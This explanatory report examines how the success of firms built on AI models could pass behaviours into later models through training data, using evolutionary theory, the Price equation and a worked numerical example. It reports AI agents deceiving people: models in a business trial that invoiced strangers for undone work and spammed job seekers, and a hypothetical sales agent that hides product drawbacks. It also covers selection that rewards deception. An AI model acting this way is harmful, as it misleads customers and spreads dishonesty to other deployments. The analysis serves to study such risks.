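# How the success of firms built on AI models could shape the next generation of those models

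## What the claim is and what would have to be true

A foundation model is a large AI model that a company trains on broad data and that many firms then use to run different products. The best-known families are Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini. A law firm's contract checker, a shop's help desk and a programmer's coding tool may all send requests to the same model. Developers release new versions every few months and train each one partly on material from the use of earlier versions, including records of what people asked and the answers they got, ratings, and text that a model wrote.

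That makes a loop possible. Suppose some firms thrive because the AI they use behaves in a particular way, and their data are then used to train the next model. The behaviour could then appear in every firm that adopts the new model, including newcomers and rivals that never behaved that way. No study has yet followed a behaviour from a thriving firm into a later model. Researchers have evidence of uneven quality on parts of the loop, and that evidence is hard to judge without knowing how the parts fit together.

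### How developers make a model and how firms adapt it

A developer first trains the model on an enormous body of text, including web pages, books and computer code. At each point in the text, the model predicts the next word or piece of a word. An algorithm compares the prediction with the real text and slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the right word more likely next time. The resulting model can continue almost any text, but it makes a poor assistant because it may well follow a question with more questions instead of an answer.

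Post-training makes the pretrained model usable. The developer trains the model on example conversations, then has it produce answers and scores them. The scores may come from human raters, a second model that imitates the raters, or an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. Training then adjusts the weights to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. This process shapes much of what a user would call the model's character, including how much it flatters, how readily it admits doubt, and whether it mentions bad news without being asked. Researchers often reserve "base model" for the model before post-training, but this report uses the term for the shared model that a developer releases and other firms start from.

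A downstream firm, meaning one whose product or operations run on a foundation model, usually does not change the model's weights. Instead, it builds a scaffold around the model from standing instructions, tools, a memory of earlier work, and rules about what needs approval. A dentist's booking assistant may be just a public model with two pages of instructions and access to a calendar. Some firms also fine-tune, which means training a copy of the model on their own examples. This changes the weights only in that copy.

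A released model does not normally learn from its conversations. Its weights stay the same until somebody trains it again, and whatever an assistant seems to remember about a customer is stored in the scaffold. So a habit that benefits one firm cannot change the model that another firm uses without a new round of training.

### Two ways for a practice to spread

Successful business practices have always spread by copying, as when a manager takes a sales script to a new employer or a restaurant becomes a franchise. Firms that descend from one another this way form a lineage. In an AI-run firm, AI agents (models that plan and act through tools) make most of the operating decisions. Copying such a firm could become almost exact, because its way of working is mostly text and code. *Darwinian Competition Among Autonomous Firms*, an undated essay from the Institute for Autonomous Companies, describes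 the process in terms of variation, selection and inheritance. In its account, a builder launches dozens of variants of a company, shuts the weak ones within days and reuses the winner's whole configuration of agents, workflows and decision rules. The essay offers no data, and parts of it read like a pitch to founders. It does list regulation, customers' switching costs and the time needed to build trust in a brand as obstacles, which it expects to be weakest in purely digital markets.

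A practice could also spread through training data, without anyone having to copy the firm. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes how this can happen with ordinary users. People who get a correct plan or working code from a model are more likely to publish it than people who get a bad result. The next model trains on a scrape of the web, so the users' choices act as a hidden reward in its training. The paper gives the example of GPT-3.5, which OpenAI trained on web data that by then included texts people had produced with GPT-3 and thought worth sharing. Some would call this "Lamarckian" inheritance, after the old idea that parents pass on traits they acquired during life.

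Copying spreads a scaffold only to the firms that want it. When a tendency is instead trained into the model's weights, along with whatever the model learns from everyone else's data, every firm that upgrades gets the tendency.

One argument about AI-run firms borrows from Darwin. If firms that cut corners grow and are copied while scrupulous ones fail, corner-cutting becomes common even though nobody wanted it to. But this selection requires differences between firms that their copies inherit, and a shared model should limit those differences. Two rivals using the same model have the same weights. When the developer updates the model, both lineages lose whatever quirks the old one had. Their copies then inherit only the scaffold around the model, which people can read and edit.

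That is somewhat reassuring, but less so if traits can also spread through training data. A self-serving trait, one that benefits the firm at its customers' expense, could then spread without any firm reproducing, and could reach firms that had competed honestly. Pooling the data also has an advantage, because a developer can train the trait out for every firm at once, though only if it finds the trait.

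### Four channels into the next model

The most obvious channel is usage data, which record the prompts, the outputs, the actions an agent took and what the user did next. When a travel company's assistant plans a week in Lisbon and the customer books it, the log contains the whole exchange and the booking. If the customer then posts the itinerary on a blog, a developer may collect it from the public web without seeing the log.

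Preference feedback contains less information because it records only which outputs people liked or kept, not why. A programmer who accepts suggested lines of code with a keypress gives such feedback hundreds of times a day, probably without ever thinking of it as a rating. If people like an answer because it leaves out bad news, training on their reactions favours answers that leave it out.

Successful firms could also shape later models through synthetic data, which is training data written by a model. The company behind a popular maths-tutoring app might have its model write fifty thousand lessons in the style of those that kept pupils subscribed, and sell them to an AI developer. The new lessons would share the old ones' good explanations, along with whatever kept pupils subscribed without teaching them anything.

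Distillation means training one model to imitate the outputs of another. For example, a start-up could send a hundred thousand customer e-mails to a rival's chatbot, collect the replies and train its own model on them, all without the rival's consent or knowledge. The start-up will presumably choose to imitate a chatbot that is doing well.

These channels overlap (an accepted line of code, for example, is both a usage record and a rating), but they raise different questions about consent and about how much of a firm's conduct influences the next generation of models.

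### Five links, and one invented firm

For success in the market to shape the next model, five things have to be true.

1. A trait, meaning a measurable tendency in behaviour, helps a firm succeed.
2. Success raises the firm's data weight, that is, how much its data count in training relative to other firms' data.
3. The data reach a developer.
4. Training picks up the trait.
5. The next model shows the trait in other firms' hands.

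All five conditions have to hold for the same trait. Evidence that flattery keeps customers and that a tendency to write short sentences passes from one model to the next would not establish the claim for either trait.

A hypothetical sales agency sells other companies' software and uses AI agents for nearly everything, including finding prospects, writing e-mails, holding calls and drawing up contracts. The agents tend to understate drawbacks. For example, when a clinic asks whether a booking system will work with its old patient database, an agent writes that integration is straightforward, although it would take six weeks and a paid consultant. One could measure this habit by the share of a product's known drawbacks that an agent mentions when a buyer asks. That share might be three in ten at this agency and seven in ten at a rival using the same model.

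For the first link to hold, the habit has to help the firm's business on balance, since the clinic may sign and later cancel, complain or sue. A signature enters the records within days and a cancellation perhaps a year later, so a developer may train on the signature before the cancellation appears. Evidence about this link comes from trials in which AI agents run real businesses and from consumer products whose developers train on users' reactions. Those products show what people reward when they cannot easily check an answer.

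If the agency wins twice as many contracts as its rival, it holds more sales conversations, so a developer that samples such conversations at random will draw more of them from the agency. If the developer keeps only the conversations that ended in a sale, the agency's share of the training data rises further. If the developer caps how much any one customer can contribute, or removes near-duplicates, the extra contracts may hardly change that share. Developers rarely publish these details, so a worked model with explicit assumptions is about the best way to see how much each choice matters.

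The third link depends more on contracts and sales than on machine learning. The agency's agreement with its developer may rule out training on its records, or the agency may have agreed to share them for a discount, or it may go bankrupt and sell them. The agency also has a reason to keep them to itself. Lukic, Kataeva and colleagues (2025), in *Why CEOs Need to Prepare for AI-Only Rivals*, an article for the consultancy BCG, imagine future firms without employees that learn from every client interaction and improve faster than their competitors. A firm that sees its records as a source of that advantage will be reluctant to let them be used to train a model its competitors can rent. Distillation and public posting partly get around this reluctance, so the four channels need separate treatment.

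If the transcripts do reach the training data, training will make the new model more likely to write what the agency's agents wrote. The model might pick up only their cheerful tone, or it might learn to understate drawbacks, either just on sales calls or everywhere. The habit of understating drawbacks may come from an instruction in the agency's scaffold. If the transcripts include that instruction, the model mostly gets practice in following such instructions. If someone has removed it, the transcripts show an agent playing down problems unasked, and training on them would build the habit into the model's weights.

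The developer's post-training for honesty works in the opposite direction, and Corrêa and colleagues warn that users' choices could clash with this kind of safety training. Researchers have studied this fourth link in the laboratory by training models on selected outputs, synthetic data and another model's answers.

Last, a hospital that has never heard of the agency upgrades to the new model and asks it to compare two scanners. With the same scaffold, the old model mentioned seven of every ten drawbacks and the new one mentions five. The agency might still not be the cause, because the web is full of sales copy that people wrote and developers change many things between versions. To find out, someone would have to train the model twice, once with the agency's records and once without, and compare the two versions at a third firm. Experiments on synthetic data and distillation come closest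 to this, but they use laboratory models and traits that the experimenters chose. The hospital can also hide the trait by instructing the model to list every drawback.

### Businesses that AI agents operate today

People still run most downstream firms, but the five links do not require firms to be run by AI. A sales agency with human managers and an AI handling its phone calls would produce much the same records as one run entirely by AI. Lukic and colleagues found in October 2025 that no true AI-only firm existed, and they expected human founders to keep setting such firms' aims and signing on their behalf for the foreseeable future.

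The closest examples so far are a handful of experiments. A well-documented one is Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco. Stan (2026) reported in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that the start-up Andon Labs rented the premises on a three-year lease and put an AI agent named Luna in charge, with a budget of $100,000, a company payment card, internet access and orders to run the shop at a profit. Luna, which runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose the stock of books, candles and games, set prices and opening hours, commissioned a muralist and hired the staff. It manages the shop through security cameras, e-mail and a phone line.

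How far Andon Market runs itself is open to dispute. In *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, described the company's businesses as having no human decision-makers. Yet Luna, the shop's AI, dismissed a worker who had come late to 17 of 23 shifts only after the company told it to look up an attendance policy that it had written and lost track of. People then reviewed the decision and carried it out, and Andon Labs is the legal employer. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relays a clerk's remark that "It's almost like I'm running the store", next to an AI with a checklist. Andon Market probably still counts as AI-run, since Luna makes most day-to-day choices. But by September its $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000, which makes it an awkward example for a claim about success.

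Other trials have gone no better commercially, though they do bear on the first link. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), each of seven models got $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. One billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done, and another collected about 780 job seekers' addresses from an online forum and spammed them. Total revenue was zero. This is weak evidence that dishonesty is unprofitable, because the company voided all the invoices at once and nobody can know whether some recipients would have paid. Invoicing strangers is also a cruder tactic than giving a soothing answer to a clinic that already wants to buy.

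In December 2026, Andon Labs published *Make Me a Million-Bench*, a test in which three models each started five real businesses. According to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), each business had $1,000, a bank account, web hosting and e-mail, and the rules banned cold outreach and required easy refunds. Those rules ruled out many pushy sales tactics, so we can learn little from the test about whether understating drawbacks makes a business more money.

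Its results are more useful for the second link. All fifteen businesses lost money. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the smallest average loss, $89, and made no sales. *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 新智元, relays Andon Labs' explanation that Astra had concluded, more from pessimism than from data, that doing nothing was most profitable. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 made eleven of the twelve sales and lost an average of $203 per business. A developer that favoured records from the most profitable businesses would therefore have trained its next model on Astra's inactivity, while one that favoured records of completed sales would have trained it almost entirely on Claude's.

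## Whether "Lamarckian" is the right description

If a developer trained its next model on the records of those fifteen businesses, the model would start out with habits that earlier agents had learned at work. The process could be called "Lamarckian" because the model would inherit what its predecessors had acquired. In the theory that the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste de Lamarck published in 1809, giraffes that stretch for high leaves have calves with longer necks. Biologists have mostly rejected the idea since August Weismann's work in the 1890s, because they know of no mechanism that carries a change in the body back into the genes.

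Economists kept using the word "Lamarckian." Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter applied it in 1982 to a theory in which firms run on routines (settled ways of doing things) and can change them. Herbert Simon and Friedrich Hayek also described social evolution as Lamarckian. The word appeals because a firm that discovers a better sales script can teach it to a new branch the next week, without waiting for firms with worse scripts to fail.

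"Lamarckian" also implies a line of descent, in which the firm that learned a trick is the ancestor of the firms that inherit it. This may not be true of firms built on AI models.

### What the word requires

*Dismantling Lamarckism* (Hodgson and Knudsen, 2006) sets a stricter test for calling inheritance "Lamarckian" than most users of the word had applied. There must be a genotype, meaning a stored set of instructions, and a phenotype, meaning the body and behaviour that develop from those instructions in a particular environment. Inheritance is Lamarckian if a trait that develops during an organism's life strengthens its own instructions for that trait, and reproduction then passes the strengthened instructions on. If passing something on were enough, catching a virus would count. In the giraffe example, the calf inherits a greater tendency to grow a long neck rather than the long neck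 itself, which, as Hodgson and Knudsen point out, would not fit in the womb.

Even on an imaginary planet where this happened, they argue, it would cause problems. Many of the changes a body goes through are damage, so calves would inherit rheumatism and failing eyesight along with the longer neck unless natural selection weeded those out. Some mechanism would also have to translate the longer neck back into the right changes to the right instructions, and a mistake might produce larger feet instead.

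Their objection to calling economies Lamarckian is based on how people learn from each other. If ideas are the genotype, then spreading an idea just copies a genotype, and nobody inherits an acquired character. Practice does strengthen a habit, but an apprentice learns by imitating what the master does, and picks up the same thing whether or not the behaviour has become ingrained in the master. The strengthening of the master's habit is the one properly Lamarckian step, and it leads into what they call a "causal cul-de-sac". The same is true of a firm's routines, which rest on the habits of its staff.

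Nelson (2007) answered their paper with a comment in the same journal, and Hodgson and Knudsen (2007) replied in *Evolutionary theorizing beyond Lamarckism*. The exchange did not settle the matter. Four years later, the economist Pavel Pelikan wrote that most evolutionary economists thought economic evolution was partly Lamarckian, and that he found Hodgson and Knudsen's dissent hard to understand.

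Hodgson and Knudsen thought he had misread them. In *Agreeing on generalised Darwinism* (2011), they accept that what people and firms do can alter their own habits and routines, and call the label "Lamarckian" "misleading (rather than strictly wrong)". Hodgson makes the same correction in *Social Evolution is Lamarckian*, a note from the same year, to Alex Mesoudi, who had reported that the pair considered culture strictly non-Lamarckian. This milder position is more useful here because it concerns what the word would lead a reader to expect.

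### Model weights as the genotype

The natural mapping treats a model's weights as the genotype and a firm's conduct as the phenotype. The same weights produce different conduct in a hospital and in a sales agency, much as the same seed grows differently in different soils. Suppose the agency's AI agents gradually start understating drawbacks because buyers respond well to it. The developer then trains the next model on the transcripts, and that model understates drawbacks without being prompted to.

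In some respects this passes the test more easily than human learning does. The apprentice could pick up the master's patter by watching, but other firms get the agency's habit through the new model only if training writes it into the weights, and the equivalent step did not pass on human habits. Firms then receive an exact copy of the weights, which is the direct copying of instructions that Hodgson and Knudsen find in genes but not in habits. Training also supplies the back-translation that biology lacks. Nobody has to know which of the billions of numbers produce a soothing answer, because the algorithm calculates small changes to them that make such an answer more likely. Training can still produce the equivalent of larger feet, such as a model that is cheerful about everything.

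"Lamarckian" is not quite right because Lamarck's giraffe alters its own genotype, while the agency's copy of the weights stays the same. The developer changes a different set of weights, perhaps one it is training from scratch. The description could still work if all the copies of a model were treated as a single organism with thousands of bodies, so that what happens to one body alters the genotype they all share. A model that learns from its own deployment data would then evolve in a Lamarckian way. The firm would not, because its habit goes into a common pool that rivals draw on as freely as its own spin-offs do.

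The origin of the habit also matters. The first step of the test assumes that the genotype already contains instructions for the character and that experience strengthens them. That fits a model with a slight lean towards good news that sales work brings out, but not an agency whose manager typed "do not volunteer drawbacks" into the scaffold. The manager's instruction comes from outside the weights, so the resulting behaviour is more like a docked tail than a stretched neck, though training on transcripts that omit the instruction could still make it hereditary.

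The point about injuries also applies here. Business logs are full of wrong invoices and lost customers, and a developer that trained on all of them would pass on the mistakes. Somebody has to select which records to use, and the choice between Astra's smaller losses and Claude's sales showed how much the criterion can matter.

### Scaffolds as a second set of instructions

A firm's scaffold is also a store of instructions. "Lamarckian" fits rather well here, because a firm's experience can change these instructions and copies of the firm inherit the changes. Suppose the agency's agent loses a sale after mentioning the six weeks of integration work, and writes a note in its memory file to raise such things only after the demonstration. The note changes how the agent behaves from then on. If the owner clones the agency, the clone starts with the note, which changes its behavior too.

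If the owner edits the prompt and copies the file to a second agency, Hodgson and Knudsen would call that copying a blueprint, with no acquired conduct in it. So two scaffolds with identical wording could have got that wording through different kinds of inheritance, depending on whether an agent wrote the line in response to what happened or a person wrote it in advance.

The distinction between stored instructions and behavior matters in practice. A second shop cloned from Andon Market's files would have inherited Luna's forgotten attendance policy even though the first shop was not following it. Anyone studying a lineage of AI-run firms would therefore need to record both the agents' stored instructions and their behavior.

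A firm's scaffold and its model's weights also interact. A scaffold tuned to one model may produce different behaviour with the next because the weights have changed, so a firm can pass on its instructions word for word without passing on its behaviour.

### What the weights leave behind

A model's weights can store ways of acting, such as how an agent opens a negotiation, how much bad news it puts in a report, and how far ahead it plans before spending money. They may even store know-how that a written manual would miss. Hodgson and Knudsen stress that much of the know-how in a firm's routines is tacit, so newcomers have to observe and practise it. Transcripts record a good deal of this know-how without anyone spelling it out, and a model trained on them can learn a way of haggling that no one at the firm could describe.

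Much of firms' success comes from things other than how they act. The agency may have won its contracts because a parent company lent it money, or because it opened a year before anyone else. It may hold the only licence to resell a popular booking system, or have a name that clinics already trust. A model trained on the agency's records would not acquire the licence, though it might learn about it.

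Training can easily reinforce habits that did not cause a firm's success. If the agency thrived because of its licence, its transcripts would still enter the data as those of a successful firm. They would include its habit of understating drawbacks, although that habit had contributed nothing or had even lost it some sales. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith treats the cause of success as one measure of how Darwinian a process is. In the clearest cases, individuals succeed because of their own features and not by accident. Where luck and money decide which firms thrive, selection has little effect on conduct, and the next model inherits whatever habits the lucky firms had.

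### What would be evolving

Natural selection needs individuals that differ, differences that affect how well they do, and offspring that resemble their parents. The data route fails the last requirement if the individuals are firms. A zebra that is good at escaping lions leaves more foals than other zebras, and the foals are good at escaping too. When the agency wins twice as many contracts as its rival, its success may shift the next model towards one of its habits. But the rival can rent that model on the same day at the same price, so the shift doesn't favour the agency's successors.

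That undercuts one fear about ruthless AI-run firms, that their lineages will crowd out everyone else's. They could still do so by copying scaffolds or reinvesting profits, but their influence on the weights would make their competitors more like them. A firm whose records dominate the training data might find the new model easier to work with, since its scaffold would suit the model's defaults, but that advantage seems small.

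Blending inheritance, an older theory than Lamarck's, better describes what pooling does. Before biologists understood genes, many supposed that offspring blend their parents' traits, as paints mix. The engineer Fleeming Jenkin objected in 1867 that blending would dilute any new trait before selection could build on it. If parents pair at random, blending does halve the variance in each generation. Now suppose that the agency mentions three drawbacks in ten, its rival mentions seven, both supply equal amounts of data, and training simply averages them. Both firms then start from a model that mentions five, so the difference between them does not survive in the weights. If the agency's data count double, the figure falls to a little over four, again for both firms. The shift depends on how closely the trait is associated with data weight, and a covariance formula gives its exact size.

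Training doesn't have to average conflicting habits, however. A model can learn to play down drawbacks on sales calls and to list them in full in hospital reports. The same weights then hold both habits, and the prompt determines which one appears, much as a hybrid pea plant carries the factor for white flowers without showing it. Such a trait would be hard to spot at most firms but would reappear in settings like the one it came from.

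Bacteria can pass genes to neighbours that are not their offspring, sometimes across species, so antibiotic resistance can reach strains that never evolved it. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich compare AI development to this horizontal transfer. They were answering the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who had argued in 2023 that competition among AI developers already meets the minimal conditions for natural selection and will favour selfish systems. They reply that a process can meet those conditions and still be only marginally Darwinian. Using Godfrey-Smith's framework, they compare cases by criteria such as how faithfully traits are copied, whether changes come in small steps, and whether inheritance runs strictly from parent to offspring. They argue that the more that improvements pass between lineages, the more tangled the tree of descent becomes and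 the less effect natural selection has.

The data route scores low on most of these measures. Weights are copied perfectly, but a trait is copied only roughly as it passes from conduct through training into new conduct. Changes arrive in large jumps, with each release. Nearly all of the inheritance is sideways. The data route still differs from gene transfer in bacteria in one respect. A transferred gene reaches only some cells, and the cells it harms die, whereas a base model reaches all its users at once. They can't take its better arithmetic without its salesmanship, except by writing instructions against the salesmanship. Selection against a harmful trait then has to act on whole models, when customers switch developers, and there are only a handful of leading developers.

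If anything evolves, it is therefore a shared stock of ways of acting that are tried out in firms. A habit spreads when it is well represented in the records a developer keeps, and business success is only one way for that to happen. For example, an agent that talks a lot produces more text than one that closes the same deal in two lines, so its habits can take up more of the records.

### Breeders, ecosystems and the market

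Although this process is loose, it could still lead somewhere nobody intended. The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels raised this worry in general terms in *PNAS* in April 2026. They wrote about "evolvable AI", meaning systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. The abstract, reprinted in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, describes two kinds of scenario. In a breeder scenario, humans set the criteria for success and control reproduction. In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. According to the abstract, selfish replication under those conditions reliably produces cheating, parasitism and deception.

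The second pattern already occurs in simple programs. In the Tierra experiment, small programs copied themselves inside a computer's memory and competed for space and processing time. Parasites that exploited other programs emerged, though no one had designed them.

*Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, in The Brighter Side of News, reports that the paper also counts Lamarckian inheritance, in which learned improvements are written back into heritable forms, among the reasons AI could evolve faster than life did. By Hodgson and Knudsen's test, the term fits an agent that saves its lessons in files its own copies will inherit. When lessons from many firms go into one base model, change can still be fast, because one training run can spread a habit to every customer, but the lessons don't pass from parent to offspring.

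Boudry replied in July 2026 with a letter to the journal, "Domesticated, not feral", and makes the case more fully in the essay *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, which draws on earlier work with Friederich. Boudry argues that people have bred AI for obedience and helpfulness, much as they bred dogs, and that selfishness would become likely only if systems escaped and reproduced unsupervised. Müller and colleagues see the Darwin Gödel Machine, a self-modifying coding agent, as edging towards an ecosystem, but even there, versions are selected to produce offspring based on their scores on coding tests that people chose.

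A developer that trains on market-driven data fits neither scenario neatly. It has complete control over reproduction, since no base model trains or releases itself, but less control over the criteria. When it keeps the conversations that ended in a sale, it chooses sales as the measure, and buyers determine which behaviour scores well. The clinic wanted a working booking system and the developer wanted a useful assistant. Neither chose to have drawbacks understated, and the agency may not have chosen it either.

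Müller and colleagues make a similar argument in passages that Boudry quotes. They write that many selectors shape which systems spread, and that this "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology". Even if a developer selects for docility, downstream platforms may select for engagement or for evading filters, and markets may put speed ahead of safety. Boudry answers that selection by many breeders is still breeding. Thousands of farmers and dog owners shaped medieval crops and breeds, often without meaning to, and no one was in charge. Harm can follow, as it did when tobacco companies designed cigarettes to be addictive, but Boudry attributes it to human aims such as profit rather than to blind evolution. He adds that having such a variety of breeders makes AI less likely to converge on one selfish type, just as dog breeds diverged.

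The reply about farmers seems right, and it makes the word "breeder" less comforting, because people who select unintentionally can produce traits they would have rejected if asked. The reply about dogs fails for pooled data. Dog breeds diverged because breeders kept their stock apart, whereas a developer that trains one model on everyone's records combines the effects of all the buyers' choices. Idiosyncratic preferences may then cancel out, but any preference that most buyers share will add up. For example, most buyers probably like to hear that integration will be straightforward.

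*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) argues that testing can judge a complex system only by its visible behaviour, or "phenotype", and so may miss rare catastrophic failures. A figure caption from their paper, reproduced in *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* on the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research site, adds that farm breeders chose traits that did not affect their control of the animals, while AI breeders select for cognitive capacity, which may erode control. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, accepts the point about testing but notes that dog breeders worked from visible traits for millennia without knowing genetics.

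A sales habit is less dangerous than loss of control, but the same testing problem applies. A developer that checks only whether answers are polite and factually correct could pass a model that leaves out relevant information. Dog breeders lived with their dogs, so they could notice behavior that a test like this would miss.

Boudry also argues in that essay that deception in nature requires a feedback loop in which successful deceivers leave more copies, and that a deployed language model has no such loop because its future propagation doesn't depend on whether it deceives anyone. The data route would weaken this argument. If developers favour conversations that ended in a sale, a soothing answer that closed the deal goes into the training set and a candid one that lost it does not, so the tendency to soothe becomes more common in the next model because it led to sales. Nobody has to intend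 this, just as a moth doesn't have to want its wings to look like eyes. Boudry adds that developers retrain their models when they see deceptive behaviour, which does counter the tendency, but only where they notice it.

How far a developer has drifted from breeding can be measured, at least in part. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators can't use the contrast between breeder and ecosystem until someone quantifies it. For the data route, sensible first measures would be the share of training examples that a developer kept because of a commercial outcome, and the share of those examples that anyone checked for honesty.

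### Choosing winners without designing them

Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, works out what can happen when people control only part of the process. In the model, AI programs design their own successors. Humans can't dictate what the programs design, but they decide how much computing power each program's descendants get, and Harris calls that allocation the program's fitness. If *y*(*t*) lists how much there is of each program in generation *t*, then

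*y*(*t* + 1) = *Q F* *y*(*t*)

where *F* multiplies each program's amount by its fitness and *Q* divides the result among the descendants it is likely to design. Humans set *F* but not *Q*.

Rewarding whatever does best today guarantees little about the long run. One program might have a fitness of three and descendants that all have a fitness of one, while another program and all its descendants have a fitness of two. The first line leads by three to two after one generation, but trails by three to four after two and by three to 1,024 after ten. In the long run, a line's fate depends on what Harris calls its lineage exponent, which is the geometric mean over time of its descendants' average fitness in each generation. Fitness across the population need not rise, and can even sink towards zero. But if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance of producing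 a "locked" copy of itself, the population converges on the highest fitness it can reach.

High fitness is good only if fitness reflects what people want. Harris considers a case in which fitness is the sum of real usefulness and deception, and evolution increases both. If the harm a program can do has no limit, catastrophe remains possible even when fitness reaches its maximum.

Today's developers have more control than the humans in Harris's model. They choose the training method as well as the winners, and can discard a model that tests badly. Harris's lines of descent also never merge, whereas pooled training merges them at every release, so the results about lineages do not apply to firms that share a model. The result about deception seems likely to apply, because it needs only a score that usefulness and deception can both raise, and sales are such a score. If clinics sign partly because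 the advice is good and partly because it sounds good, the conversations a developer keeps will tend to contain more advice that is good and more that sounds good.

Harris's tentative remedy is to base reproduction on purely objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computational task, rather than human judgement. A signed contract reflects what the clinic believed before it tried the product, so it still depends on human judgement even though no rater gave an opinion. Testing whether the booking system can read the old patient database would be much closer to this remedy, but the developer would have to wait six weeks for the result, and the agency would have to be willing to share it.

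## A worked model of how firms' data could shift the next model

If a developer keeps mainly the conversations that ended in a sale, its next model will probably soothe buyers more than the last one did. The size of the change depends on how much data each firm supplies and how heavily the developer uses it. A small calculation with made-up numbers can show how these two factors combine, but not how large the effect is at any real company.

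Take as the trait the share of sales calls on which an AI agent assures the buyer, without having checked, that a product will work with the buyer's existing systems. A level of 0.10 means one call in ten. The formula is

next model's trait = (1 − *k*) × *a* + *k* × *z_w*

Here *a* is the level the new model would have if the developer left out firms' records and trained it on everything else, such as books, web pages and the developer's own exercises. The term *k* is the influence of deployment data after filtering, which ranges from 0, if the developer uses no such data, to 1, if nothing else counts. The term *z_w* is the firms' average trait, with each firm counted in proportion to its data weight. Treating training as an average is a simplification, but it is the easiest place to start.

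### Four firms and one new model

Suppose *a* is 0.10 and *k* is 0.2. Four firms sell software with the same current model, but their scaffolds make some agents more careful than others. The sales agency is thriving, while the reseller is close to bankruptcy.

| Firm | Trait | Data weight |
|---|---|---|
| Reseller | 0.05 | 1 |
| Dealer | 0.10 | 1 |
| Web shop | 0.15 | 2 |
| Sales agency | 0.30 | 6 |

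Multiplying each trait by its weight, adding the results and dividing by the total weight of 10 gives a *z_w* of 0.225. The next model's trait is then 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.225, or 0.125. Its agents give the unchecked assurance on one call in eight at every firm that adopts the model without instructing it otherwise. The rise is modest, even though the agency supplies 60% of the firms' data and has three times the outside level of the habit, because most of the new model's behaviour still comes from other data.

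The result changes a good deal with whose records the developer gets.

| Records the developer uses | *z_w* | Next model's trait |
|---|---|---|
| All four firms, by data weight | 0.225 | 0.125 |
| All four firms, equally | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| All except the agency | 0.1125 | 0.1025 |
| Only the reseller | 0.05 | 0.09 |

A developer that caps each customer's contribution gets roughly the equal-weight result. If the agency withholds its records, its success has no effect on the next model and the habit hardly changes. If the failing reseller is the only firm that sells its records, the next model becomes more careful than the outside data alone would make it. This could plausibly happen, because a firm in trouble may have more reason to sell than a healthy one, as in the sale of a bankrupt airline's records.

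The figures for partial data assume that *k* stays at 0.2 however few records arrive, but fewer records might have less influence. If *k* is instead the firms' share of all the data, with 10 units from the firms and 40 from elsewhere, losing the agency's 6 units cuts it to about 0.09. The next model then has 0.101, or 0.099 if only the reseller's single unit arrives. On that assumption, a failing firm's records matter little unless the developer has few other records or gives the firm's records extra weight.

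### Where the covariance comes in

The weighted average has a useful second form:

*z_w* = plain average of *z* + Cov(*w*, *z*) / average *w*

Here *z* is a firm's trait and *w* is its data weight. Cov is the covariance, which measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. It equals the average of the product *wz* minus the product of the averages of *w* and *z*, which in the example is 0.5625 − 2.5 × 0.15 = 0.1875. Dividing this by the average weight of 2.5 gives 0.075, and adding the unweighted average of *z*, 0.15, gives 0.225 again.

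This splits the rise from 0.10 to 0.125 into two parts. The firms' scaffolds have already made the habit more common than in the outside data, which contributes 0.010 even if every firm's records count equally. The remaining 0.015 comes from the covariance between the habit and data weight. If that covariance were zero, only the 0.010 would remain, however unequal the firms were. So a rise in the next model would not by itself show that firms' success contributed to it.

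The covariance is half of an equation that George Price published in 1970 to describe how a population's average trait changes between generations:

change in average *z* = Cov(*w*, *z*) / average *w* + average of (*w* × Δ*z*) / average *w*

Biologists usually take *w* to be the number of offspring. The covariance is the selection term. The other part, the transmission term, measures how far offspring differ from their parents (Δ*z*), for instance through mutation. In pooled training, *w* is the data weight, and every firm has the same "offspring", the next model. Selection contributes +0.075, and transmission contributes −0.10 because the outside data reduce the habit. The new model starts at 0.125, below the firms' average of 0.15 but above the 0.10 that the outside data alone would have given.

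Selection can also happen inside a firm. The anthropologists' version of Price's equation splits the selection term into a covariance between groups and an average covariance within them, and *Cultural multilevel selection of institutions for sustainable social metabolism* (2026) sets out this split for communities that share resources. Suppose that all four firms had the habit on 10% of calls and were equally successful. If calls with the assurance closed twice as often, and the developer kept only calls that closed, the habit would appear in 18% of the kept calls. The next model would show the habit on 11.6% of calls, even though no firm had grown faster than the others. When a developer filters by outcome, differences between firms may therefore contribute less to the problem than selection within them.

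### The same equation inside a training run

In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) derived Price's equation for reinforcement learning, the kind of post-training in which a model produces answers and training strengthens the ones that score well. Their population is pairs of prompts and answers, and the factor by which an update makes an answer more or less likely corresponds to its number of offspring. If the answers that become more likely tend to contain a trait, the trait becomes more common, whether or not anyone meant to reward it. They compare this to the silver foxes that the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred for tameness from 1959, which also developed floppy ears.

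In a simulation with 8,192 possible prompt-answer pairs, training rewarded a hidden quality, and some answers had a trait that did not affect the reward. The trait spread during training when it was more common among high-quality answers and declined when it was more common among poor ones. The agency's unchecked assurances could spread in the same way even if they won no contracts.

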